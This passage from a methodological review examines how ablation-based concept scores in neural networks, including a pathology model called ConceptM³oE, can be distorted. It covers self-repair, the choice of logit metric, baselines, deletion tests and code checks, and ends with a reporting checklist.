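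The "counterweight" class also includes units that don't oppose anything in the intact model. Another Mistral neuron has an $\text{own}_r$ of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093. Its contribution is almost 0 at the natural dose and rises to 0.19 at full reversal, which is how a dormant backup would behave. The classification depends only on the slope, so a good fit doesn't show that a unit was opposing the signal before the ablation.

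### What would decide between the two accounts?

In both accounts, later components offset part of the loss. The accounts differ on what those components contribute before the loss, and on whether their response starts at a threshold or grows steadily from the beginning.

In GPT-2 small, the eight backup heads already contributed 0.57 logits before the ablation, so as a group they were neither dormant nor opposing the answer. Ahmad and colleagues tested the same task and found that seven of the ten heads they could influence followed a straight line with a negative slope. The two findings are compatible because a head's contribution can be positive and still grow as the signal weakens.

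The shape of the backups' response would be more decisive. Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads one after another and found that the backups responded more each time. That fits a steady response, but removing whole heads in three steps can't rule out a threshold. A better experiment would weaken the main heads gradually and record each backup separately. A response that grew in proportion to the weakening from the start would support Ahmad and colleagues, while one that stayed flat and then rose suddenly would support a backup that switches on.

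Predictions made before the ablation would also help. Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effects as an irrelevant component, but their proof doesn't cover the weights. Identifying the eight backups from the weights alone would be strong evidence for a standing connection.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found evidence of both mechanisms on the same name-copying task. When they zeroed ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits of the correct name's lead. Heads that normally suppress the predicted name accounted for 0.32 of this by suppressing it less. The remaining heads and neuron blocks contributed 0.51, and normalization contributed about 0.14. Gupta and colleagues call the 0.51 a backup response, but it is the net change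 across all those remaining components, so it could include neurons that had been reducing the name's lead and stopped.

They also tested how the balance changes with model size. They removed heads with a similar direct contribution in each model, then froze the responding heads at their original outputs. The table gives the results in logits for the smallest and largest of six Pythia models.

| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the lead | Fall with backup heads frozen | Fall with backup and suppressing heads frozen |
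|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 12 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The small model offset slightly more than the whole loss, and most of this compensation disappeared only when the suppressing heads were frozen too. In the large model, more than two thirds of the loss reached the output, and freezing the backup heads made more difference than then freezing the suppressing heads too. Both accounts may therefore be partly right, in proportions that depend on the model. All these figures come from one kind of sentence, so the balance could differ on other tasks.

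### When can self-repair affect a concept score?

If a concept's vector goes straight into a linear head, self-repair can't affect its score because no component after the head can compensate for the missing concept. This applies to the biomarkers in ConceptM³oE if each pathway's head is a single linear layer. With a nonlinear head, the score can miss the contributions of redundant concepts or double-count those of concepts that work together, even without self-repair.

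Self-repair can occur when the researcher reruns later parts of the model, for example by replacing a morphology concept and recomputing the biomarkers. In the second section's illustration, the rise in H3K27M's contribution would count as self-repair, and it more than cancels the loss of necrosis. CCW-Net's head can have an effect similar to normalization, because zeroing one concept raises the attention weights of the others.

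The risk is probably greater for concepts that are directions in the middle of an ordinary image classifier, as in Visual-TCAV, because many layers run after the removal. McGrath and colleagues cite earlier research in which image networks with skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past it unchanged) behaved like collections of shallower networks. This makes redundancy likely, but it isn't evidence of self-repair, which has been measured only in language models in the studies discussed here. The comparison suggested earlier for ConceptM³oE would also test for self-repair in an image network with skip connections. If the class logit falls further when the later layers' outputs are frozen than when they are recomputed, those layers were offsetting part of the removal's effect.

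## Does a change in one class logit show a change in the prediction?

A classifier's prediction depends on the differences between its class logits, but a logit-ablation score measures the change in only one logit. Suppose that, for one slide, a three-class model with a single pathway outputs logits of 3 for high-grade, 1 for low-grade and 0 for non-glial, and ablating a component changes them to 1, −1 and −2. The component scores +2 for every class. Under the usual interpretation, it supports all three diagnoses, yet the probabilities stay at 84%, 11% and 4%.

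Adding a constant $k$ to every logit multiplies each exponential in softmax by the same factor, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_c+k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+k}} = \frac{e^{k}\,e^{z_c}}{e^{k}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A positive score is therefore not yet evidence for one class over another.

### Training leaves the common part free

Such a shift could easily occur in ConceptM³oE. Wang and colleagues train it with losses that depend on the class logits only through softmax, so no loss would change if a pathway's head added the same amount to all four logits, even an amount that depended on the necrosis vector.

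In the worked example from the second section, the head weights for one class are (1, −0.5), and the score with the negative embedding as the baseline is 0.70. Subtracting 2 from the first weight of every class changes this class's weights to (−1, −0.5) and its score to −0.50, but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Two models that predict the same probabilities on every slide can therefore give opposite-signed scores to the same concept. Training methods that shrink weights discourage a large weight component shared by all classes, but they don't remove it.

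The published gradient × input attributions have the same weakness. H3K27M has one of the three largest biomarker attributions for high-grade, low-grade and non-glial tumours, at 1.73, 2.44 and 1.31. The marker may help the model tell these classes apart, but a vector that added a similar amount to every logit would also have large attributions for all of them.

### The remedies on one example

Several other measures do not change when all the logits shift by the same amount. To compare them, suppose a second ablation changes the logits from (3, 1, 0) to (1, 0, −3). In the table, Δ is the intact model's value minus the value after ablation, $c$ is the high-grade class, $r$ is a rival class, and $\bar z$ is the average logit over the three classes.

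| Measure for high-grade | Formula | Common shift | Second ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | $\Delta z_c$ | 2 | 2 |
| Centred logit | $\Delta(z_c - \bar z)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Logit difference from low-grade | $\Delta(z_c - z_r)$ | 0 | 1 |
| Logit difference from non-glial | $\Delta(z_c - z_r)$ | 0 | −1 |
| Log-probability | $\Delta \log p_c$ | 0 | 0.16 |
| Log-odds | $\Delta \log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$ | 0 | 0.74 |
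| Probability | $\Delta p_c$ | 0 | 12 percentage points |
| Change of predicted class | Does the top class change? | No | No |

The second ablation reduces the high-grade logit's lead over low-grade by 1 and increases its lead over non-glial by 1. These changes cancel under centring, so the centred high-grade logit stays the same. The probability of high-grade still falls from 84% to 72%, because low-grade had a higher logit than non-glial.

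**Centred logits** treat every class equally, including classes with almost no chance of being predicted. McGrath and colleagues subtract the mean over a language model's whole vocabulary, where one word hardly affects the mean. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* subtracts the mean over four answer options, because a component can help the correct answer by lowering the others. With four classes, each class makes up a quarter of the mean. A concept that adds 4 to one logit and nothing to the rest has centred scores of +3, −1, −1 and −1, so a negative score doesn't necessarily mean that the concept lowered that logit.

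A logit difference depends on which competing token is used. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested whether Pythia-1B could supply the next closing bracket in a nested sequence. The right bracket ranked first about 60% of the time among all possible continuations, but at 86% of positions among closing brackets alone, because most of the errors were opening brackets, which were often legal too. A component that helps the model choose between closing and opening brackets would matter in the first comparison but could have no visible effect in the second.

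In a two-class model, the difference between the two logits fully determines the probabilities. A four-class model has several such differences, but a pathologist may already know which classes to compare. For the slide that lacked both GFAP and synaptophysin, the neuropathologist had narrowed the diagnosis to high-grade or non-glial, so the difference between those two logits would be the most useful.

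Probabilities saturate near 0 and 1. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) calculates that raising a probability from 99% to 99.9999% requires a logit increase of 9.22, although the probability rises by less than one percentage point and the log-probability by only 0.01. Saturation also hides evidence against a likely class. If a class has a probability of 99%, removing a concept that adds 2 to its log-odds lowers the probability by 6 points, but removing one that subtracts 2 raises it by only 0.9 points.

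*Forbidden Facts* recommends log-odds, which don't saturate and don't require choosing another class to compare against. But they compare the class with all the others combined, so they can't show which one gained.

**A change of predicted class** is the easiest result to explain to a clinician, but it ignores changes in confidence. The second ablation lowers high-grade by 12 points without changing the diagnosis, while a slide split 51% to 49% could change class after a trivial ablation. Accuracy has the same weakness, and Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, adds that accuracy can't show further damage once it reaches zero.

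If ConceptM³oE's final logits are weighted sums of its pathways' logits, centred logits and logit differences still add up across pathways. Probabilities and log-probabilities don't split into pathway contributions so simply. Centred logits and logit differences also need no extra runs, because a researcher can calculate them by subtracting class scores. This requires the scores for all four classes, whereas Wang and colleagues define the score for one class, either the predicted class or one that the user picks.

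### Does the choice of metric change results?

The evidence comes from language models. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) disrupted a prompt, restored one component's original value, and measured how far the right answer recovered. In one experiment, GPT-2 XL completed facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The table gives the effect of restoring blocks of neurons at the last token of the subject's name, divided by the effect of restoring them at its middle tokens.

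| Disruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| A different subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With random noise, the last token matters more by one metric and less by the other. With a different subject, it matters more by both, but using probability alone would make the processing seem much more concentrated at that token.

Measuring effects by probability also missed a component that worked against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that hurt its performance on the name-copying task. After one kind of disruption, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower that average by at most 0.03. A head's effect had to reach about −0.027 to stand out from the others, and one of the two reached only −0.022. Both heads stood out when effects were measured by logit difference.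 After a stronger disruption left the right name with a probability of 0.0005, neither head stood out by probability, but both still did by logit difference.

Zhang and Nanda therefore recommended logit differences, which also cancel the effect of a head that raises every name's logit equally. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also trust logit differences most, but advise computing several metrics. They consider the raw logit "somewhat unprincipled" because its zero point is arbitrary, although it tends to work in practice.

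They also warn that general damage to the model can change a logit difference. In their experiments, damage can lower the logit of a wrong answer that was ahead, which makes the right answer look better. In an ablation, damage is more likely to make a component look supportive. If a disruptive baseline halves the logits (3, 1, 0), high-grade's lead over low-grade falls from 2 to 1 and its probability from 84% to 63%, even if the component carried no evidence for high-grade. The centred logit and the log-probability fall too, so this kind of damage can be present even when the metrics agree.

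Later comparisons found more agreement between metrics. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studied how adding a vector inside a language model changes whether it refuses requests. Logit differences gave much the same results as a metric based on all the output probabilities. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared a metric based on an internal vector with Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the two gave nearly identical maps of important components in Llama-3.1-8B. That comparison covered one task and was made by eye.

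These results are compatible with Zhang and Nanda's, because two metrics can easily rank the same components as most important and still differ on a ratio or on a small negative effect. Neither of the later comparisons included the raw logit of a single class, so they provide little evidence that the logit-ablation score, as Wang and colleagues define it, is reliable.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) used both raw logits and probabilities to study multiple-choice answers. It used logits to find components that lowered an answer's score, an effect that softmax can shrink to a tiny change in a probability near zero. It used probabilities to separate changes specific to an answer from changes shared by the whole vocabulary. With only four tumour classes, reporting the four raw logits and the change in each probability would provide both kinds of information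 in eight numbers.

### What a chart of positive scores hides

The normalised chart from the second section leaves out negative scores. If a concept scores +1, +1, −3 and 0 in four pathways, the chart shows 50%, 50%, 0% and 0%, although the concept's net effect is −1. The third pathway has the largest effect but shows the same 0% as the fourth, which has no effect.

If all four scores are negative, the chart shows zero everywhere, so the strongest evidence against a diagnosis looks like a concept the model doesn't use.

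A shift common to all class logits can also change the chart. Suppose the first pathway's score of +1 comes entirely from the concept adding 1 to all four class logits, and the other pathways' scores include no such shift. After centring, the scores are 0, +1, −3 and 0, and the second pathway's share in the chart is 100%. Anyone who wants to show shares should centre the scores first.

Dividing by the sum of the absolute values keeps the signs, so the original scores would become +20%, +20%, −60% and 0%. These percentages still don't show the size of the effect, so the chart should also include the net score, here −1. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for studying language models, has a related measure of how much performance an intervention preserves. It keeps negative values rather than replacing them with zero, on the grounds that the sign is informative.

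### Heads with different scales

A fall of 1 in a logit is hard to interpret unless you know how far apart that head's logits usually are. If the high-grade logit leads by 2, a fall of 1 halves the lead, but if it leads by 20, the same fall cuts the lead by only 5%.

In ConceptM³oE, the pathway weight α already puts the scores on a common scale if the model adds weighted logits, but not if it averages the pathways' probabilities. For example, suppose there are two classes and two equally weighted pathways, and an ablation in each pathway lowers the leading class's logit by 2. In the first pathway, the class's lead falls from 10 to 8, and its probability falls by 0.03 percentage points. In the second, the lead goes from 1 to −1, and the probability falls by 46 percentage points. The two ablations have equal scores, but their effects on the prediction differ more than a thousandfold.

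Wang and colleagues compare attributions from two different heads. For non-glial tumours, the largest morphology attribution is 0.35, from the first head, and the largest biomarker attribution is 2.82, from the final head. They take the small morphology values as a sign that the model relies more on biomarkers for this class. But if the first head's logits were typically a tenth the size of the final head's, 0.35 would be a larger share of its head's output than 2.82. Comparing the 0.35 with the 0.72 that cellularity reaches for high-grade tumours is safer because both come from the first head.

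Separately trained models raise the same problem because, as Wiegreffe and colleagues note, their logits often differ in scale. Doubling every logit doubles every score without changing the predicted class for any slide. Wang and colleagues use ten-fold cross-validation, which trains ten models on overlapping parts of the data. If a researcher averages scores over all ten, the models with the largest logits affect the average most.

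Zhang and Nanda divide the recovery in logit difference by the gap between the intact and disrupted runs, so that 1 means full recovery. For a concept score, a similar ratio would be the lead lost divided by the original lead. In the second ablation above, this ratio is 0.5 because high-grade loses half its lead over low-grade. The ratio becomes unstable when the classes are almost tied, because losing 1 from a lead of 0.1 gives a ratio of 10. On such slides, the unscaled difference and the two probabilities are easier to interpret.

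## How can a score be tested?

Testing starts with the code, because an ablation that overwrites the wrong numbers still returns a score, and the mistake can't be detected from the score alone. A researcher can then check whether an irrelevant component scores as high, and whether the score predicts anything else about the model.

### Checking what the code replaced

Huang found such a mistake while auditing code for GPT-2 small. Each layer has twelve attention heads, and a matrix called the output projection mixes their results into the vector that the layer passes on. The code was meant to zero one head, but it zeroed a head-sized slice of the vector after the mixing.

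Suppose a layer has two heads with the values 2 and 1, and the projection outputs their sum and their difference, (3, 1). Zeroing the first head before the projection gives (1, −1). Zeroing the first number after the projection gives (0, 1), which is the output for heads with the values 0.5 and −0.5, so it has the same effect as changing both heads without removing either.

Huang compared the two versions on a copying task, in which the model reads four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the two versions' effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001, and the lists again did not overlap.

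The automatic tests in Huang's corrected code check that the ablation zeroes the requested numbers before the projection and leaves the others unchanged, and that switching it off restores the original output.

A concept model needs similar tests. The head of a ConceptM³oE pathway receives 160 numbers, 16 for each of ten concepts. If the software stores the first number of every concept before the second number of any, a block of 16 neighbouring numbers contains numbers from all ten concepts. Replacing the necrosis vector should leave the other 144 numbers unchanged, and replacing it with itself should give a score of exactly 0. If every morphology concept scores exactly 0 on every slide, the final head probably never receives the morphology vectors, as in the appendix version of the model.

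### Random controls and new data

Components chosen for their large effects on one set of examples tend to have smaller effects on the next set, because some of them were chosen by luck. Huang therefore picked the five most important heads on 100 examples and measured their effects on 100 others. Huang compared them with 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets from the same layers as the selected heads. The table shows the average fall in the log-probability of the right word, in nats, from ablating one head.

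| Heads | Average fall | Middle 90% of the 1,000 sets |
|---|---|---|
| The five selected heads | 0.412 | |
| Five random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Five other heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

No control set reached 0.412. The comparison within layers matters because four of the selected heads are in the first two layers, where any ablation might do more damage. The new data rule out luck in the choice of examples, but all the examples follow one template, so they can't show whether the heads matter for other kinds of copying.

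Huang also tested whether the heads matter more for copying than for arithmetic. The heads' effect was 0.139 nats larger on copying, but some random sets showed a similar difference (p = 0.078). In a preplanned rerun with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The heads clearly affect copying, but there is little evidence that they are specialised for it.

Huang used log-probability because accuracy left too little room for an effect. GPT-2 small got none of the arithmetic problems right and 99.5% of the copying examples right, although it typically gave the right word in copying a probability of only about 44%. A fall of 0.412 nats in log-probability lowers that to about 29%. The right word may still be the most probable one, in which case accuracy would not change.

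A pathway with ten concepts has only 120 possible sets of three, so a researcher can ablate all of them and see where the top three rank, rather than drawing control sets at random. Wang and colleagues' cross-validation already leaves each of the ten models with a group of slides it wasn't trained on, so a researcher could choose the concepts on the training slides and ablate them on the others.

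### Controls of the same size

Ranjbar and colleagues compared zeroing the highest-ranked concepts with zeroing random ones. They take a large gap between the two as evidence that the head relies on the selected concepts, but not as proof that those concepts have clean meanings or account for the whole prediction.

Training encourages sparse activations, so many randomly chosen concepts may already be close to zero, and zeroing them would change very little. Part of the gap could therefore come from the size of the change, regardless of what the concepts represent.

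A better control makes an equally large change with the wrong content. Kousar and Zia (2026) used this control in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, which studies a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process image patches as a sequence. They replaced one block's output with its average over 256 images and measured accuracy on 50,000 images. This replacement adds a vector, the average output minus the actual output, to the network's running total. For the control, they shuffled the numbers in that vector and added the shuffled vector at the same point. It has the same magnitude as the original but no longer matches what the block computed.

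In the smallest of the three models, ablating the attention block L2B4 lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, more than ablating any other block, but the shuffled vectors lowered it by 1.29 points on average. The network therefore seems to be fragile at that position, and the 1.13-point drop is no evidence about what L2B4 computes, even though an ordinary analysis would use it to rank L2B4 as the most important block. Averaged over all twelve blocks, the extra accuracy loss from the real ablations, compared with the shuffled vectors, had a 90% interval of −0.044 to +0.016 points.

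The same control showed clear differences in two image transformers. Real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than shuffled ones in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T. Some of the contrast with MambaVision arises because ablating a single block does much less damage there, 0.34 points on average compared with 2.1 and 1.7 in the transformers. The share of the damage that depends on content was about the same in the small MambaVision model as in Swin-T.

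Kousar and Zia's results also show how such a control can mislead:

- A single shuffle isn't enough. For the first block of Swin-T, one shuffle suggested that the real ablation did 1.65 points of extra damage, but the average over ten shuffles was 0.32.
- Shuffling can be too harsh. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, it cost 10.1 points and the real ablation only 1.4, probably because it put large values where the network normally has small ones. Kousar and Zia added a second control that flips signs at random and leaves each number's size in place.
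- The wrong reference set can hide a difference. On images larger than those used in training, real ablations did 0.23 points more damage than shuffled ones when the averages came from images of that size. With averages from smaller images, the difference vanished.

L2B4 may still compute something important together with other blocks. Removing all six attention blocks at once caused a drop of 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for the more damaging of two shuffled versions.

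A researcher can apply the same control to a concept's vector. In the worked example from the second section, replacing (1.7, 1.1) with the negative embedding (0.5, 1.5) adds (−1.2, 0.4) and gives a score of 0.70. Adding the shuffled vector (0.4, −1.2) instead gives (2.1, −0.1), which raises the logit and produces a score of −0.50. Two numbers can be shuffled in only one way, but with 16 numbers a researcher could draw 100 shuffles and check whether the real score lies outside the range of the shuffled scores. Doing this for all 40 concept vectors on 199 slides would take about 800,000 runs of a small head.

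### Deletion tests

In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) used a deletion test that removes concepts to check explanations of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with the text of each possible label. Their method, EZPC, describes the image and the label by their activations on 4,751 concepts. A concept's score is the product of its two activations, and the label's logit is the sum of these scores.

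| Concepts removed | Average fall in the logit | Images whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.031 | 5.9% |
| Top 3 | 0.082 | 9.9% |
| Top 5 | 0.126 | 13.2% |
| Top 10 | 0.226 | 16.9% |
| Random 10 | close to 0 | 1.4% |

The middle column is circular because the test "removes" a concept by subtracting its score from the logit, so the fall is the sum of the scores removed. The 0.031 is the average of each image's highest score. The fall would match the scores equally well if the 4,751 directions were random, because their products would still add up to the logit.

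The changes in predicted class are more informative because they also depend on the other classes. But the formula subtracts the scores from one class's logit. A concept such as "feathers" may raise the logit of every bird class in the dataset, so removing it from the image would lower the other birds' logits too. If Ozdemir and colleagues lowered only the predicted class's logit, the table probably overstates how often the prediction would change.

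The random control is also weak. On an average image, 490 of the 4,751 concepts have a score above 0.01, so ten random concepts include about one of them. The comparison mostly shows that high-scoring concepts score higher than random ones.

A deletion test also cannot check whether a concept's name is right. In Ozdemir and colleagues' explanations of the cardinal, a red bird, the leading concepts include "a red head" and "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs. If these two concepts had equal scores, deleting either would lower the logit by the same amount.

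### When the test and the score share a baseline

The circularity is harder to notice when the test involves rerunning the model. The table uses the zebra network from the first section, with stripes at 0.9 and hooves at 0.8. It shows the zebra logit as a researcher replaces the two components one after the other, either with zeros or with the averages used earlier (0.7 and 0.4).

| Order of removal | Replaced with zeros | Replaced with averages |
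|---|---|---|
| Stripes, then hooves | 3.3 → 0.6 → −1.0 | 3.3 → 2.7 → 1.9 |
| Hooves, then stripes | 3.3 → 1.7 → −1.0 | 3.3 → 2.5 → 1.9 |

A ranking is considered better if the logit falls faster as concepts are replaced in ranked order. Scores computed with a zero baseline rank stripes first, while scores computed with a mean baseline rank hooves first. Each ranking does better than the other when the test uses its own baseline. With a linear head, no other ranking can do better than the one that uses the test's baseline.

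*Back to the Baseline* found the same problem in deep networks. It compared more than 15 attribution methods for a standard image classifier, ResNet50, on over 2,000 images, and repeated the deletion test with eleven ways of replacing pixels. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement. Rankings were similarly unstable for a vision transformer. Researchers could therefore choose a replacement that favours their own method.

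The reverse test, called insertion, starts from an image made only of baseline values and restores the most important pixels first. Its rankings of methods were much more stable, but about 80% of the score came from images far outside the normal range. The rankings may therefore mainly reflect how quickly each method brings the image back to that range.

No existing replacement both removed information well and kept the images close to normal. *Back to the Baseline* proposes an image optimised to make the values in the network's last hidden layer zero, which gave a better compromise between the two. But this method assumes that zero in that layer means "no information", so it still requires a choice of what counts as neutral, now in a hidden layer rather than in the pixels.

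For concept scores, a researcher can at least use different baselines for the ranking and the test, for example by ranking concepts with the negative embedding and then replacing them with values from other slides. The researcher can also remove several concepts together and compare the fall in the logit with the sum of their separate scores. A large difference shows that the concepts interact, as in the earlier examples of redundant concepts.

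### A map that should have passed

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, ran deletion tests on an attribution map that should have scored well. They used pressure recordings from the oesophagus, chest X-rays and brain scans in which the diseased region was already marked. They computed the map with a zero baseline and erased the attributions outside that region, so no pixel in healthy tissue had any importance. They then removed the highest-ranked pixels and recorded the classifier's confidence.

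Confidence did not consistently fall quickly on any of the three datasets, as it should have if the test measured medical relevance. The results also depended on whether the replacement was the image's average, the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values, or the average healthy image.

Geiger and colleagues give two possible explanations, which their experiment can't distinguish. The replaced pixels may have produced such unusual images that the classifier's response to them hid any other effect. Or the classifier may use information outside the diseased region that a doctor outlined, in which case the test was right and the map was wrong about the classifier.

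Some researchers decided not to use deletion tests to judge whether an attribution is medically meaningful. The same caution applies to a pathologist's opinion of a concept score. If the model gives a high score to a concept the pathologist considers irrelevant, the score may be wrong, or it may accurately reflect a model that reasons badly.

### Predicting a different intervention

A score is more useful if it predicts the effects of other changes to the model. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) studied this in four language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal values as a combination of a few features out of thousands. Researchers often select features whose activations correlate with a behaviour, then ablate or amplify them to change that behaviour.

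In one example, Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the feature that a discovery method ranked first hardly changed this probability. Zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the model's internal values only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

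For the broader test, Guo and colleagues predicted the effect of zeroing single features in two ways. One multiplied the planned change by the gradient of the output, and the other used a regression of the output on the feature's activation. The gradient predicted the right direction in 91% to 97% of the ablations that had any effect, and the regression in 17% to 35%. The regression did worse than guessing partly because it used only the activation at the last position in the text, where many of the features were inactive, and a prediction of zero counted as a miss.

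The gradient's predictions were almost exact for small changes but less accurate for larger ones. When the researchers pushed the model along a feature's direction by as much as the feature's highest observed activation, the gradient still correctly predicted the direction of the effect for nearly all features. At five times that distance, most of the actual effects differed from the predictions by more than 50%.

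The pathway evidence profile from the second section resembles the discovery scores because it leaves out the head. Wang and colleagues' gradient × input attributions are closer to Guo and colleagues' gradient predictions, apart from the missing sign.

For a concept embedding model, a natural second intervention is for an expert to correct a concept from present to absent. In ConceptM³oE, this correction would leave the residual in place. In the worked example where the residual raised the score to 1.10, it would therefore lower the final logit by only 0.70. A researcher could run this comparison on every slide to see how much of each score a pathologist could change by correcting the named concept.

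### Models with a known answer

The hardest tests use a model whose correct scores are known in advance. Geiger and colleagues came close to this by adding a tumour-shaped object to a random half of a set of healthy brain scans and training a classifier to detect it. The original version of each altered scan was an exact counterfactual. The attributions matched the added object best when this original was the baseline, and the match gradually worsened as the baseline moved towards an image of zeros.

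They tested attributions for pixels, but the design would also suit concepts. A researcher could run a concept model on both versions of a scan and use the concept's vector from the healthy version as the baseline. The researcher could then compare the scores from the negative embedding, the mean and zero with the score from this real counterfactual. Nobody has published such a comparison for logit-ablation scores. An added object is much easier to recognise than most tumours, so a baseline could pass this test and still fail on real slides.

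Even in a synthetic dataset, the classifier may learn a shortcut, such as a faint edge around the added object. Setting a head's weights by hand avoids this. If the head uses only necrosis, the other nine concepts must score 0, and the score for necrosis must equal the value calculated on paper. This tests the code and the formula, but not whether the baseline is neutral for a trained model.

Testing on a task with a known answer also helps to interpret a small effect. When Kousar and Zia froze the part of MambaVision's Mamba blocks that adapts to each image, the small model lost only about one point of accuracy. This could mean that the model hardly needs this part or that the freezing code doesn't work. They ran the same code on a small Mamba language model that had to copy random sequences, a task that requires such adaptation. Copying accuracy fell from 19% to 0%, so the code could detect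 the mechanism in a model that depends on it.

### What to report

Kousar and Zia turn their results into an eight-step checklist for ablating blocks of image networks. A similar list for concept scores would ask a paper to

1. state the exact baseline, including whether a negative embedding comes from the slide itself or from an average, and whether the residual is replaced too
2. describe the reference set and its mix of classes, and recompute any averages when the type of image changes
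3. give the scores for at least two baselines and mark every concept whose sign or rank changes
4. name the metric and give the scores for all classes, so that readers can calculate the differences between them
5. confirm that replacing a vector with itself gives a score of 0 and that replacing one concept leaves the others unchanged
6. compare the scores with those of other concepts and of shuffled changes of the same size, on slides that played no part in choosing the concepts
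7. use a different replacement in any deletion test from the one behind the ranking
8. ablate pairs of concepts within each pathway, and each concept in all pathways at once, and print the results beside the sums of the separate scores.
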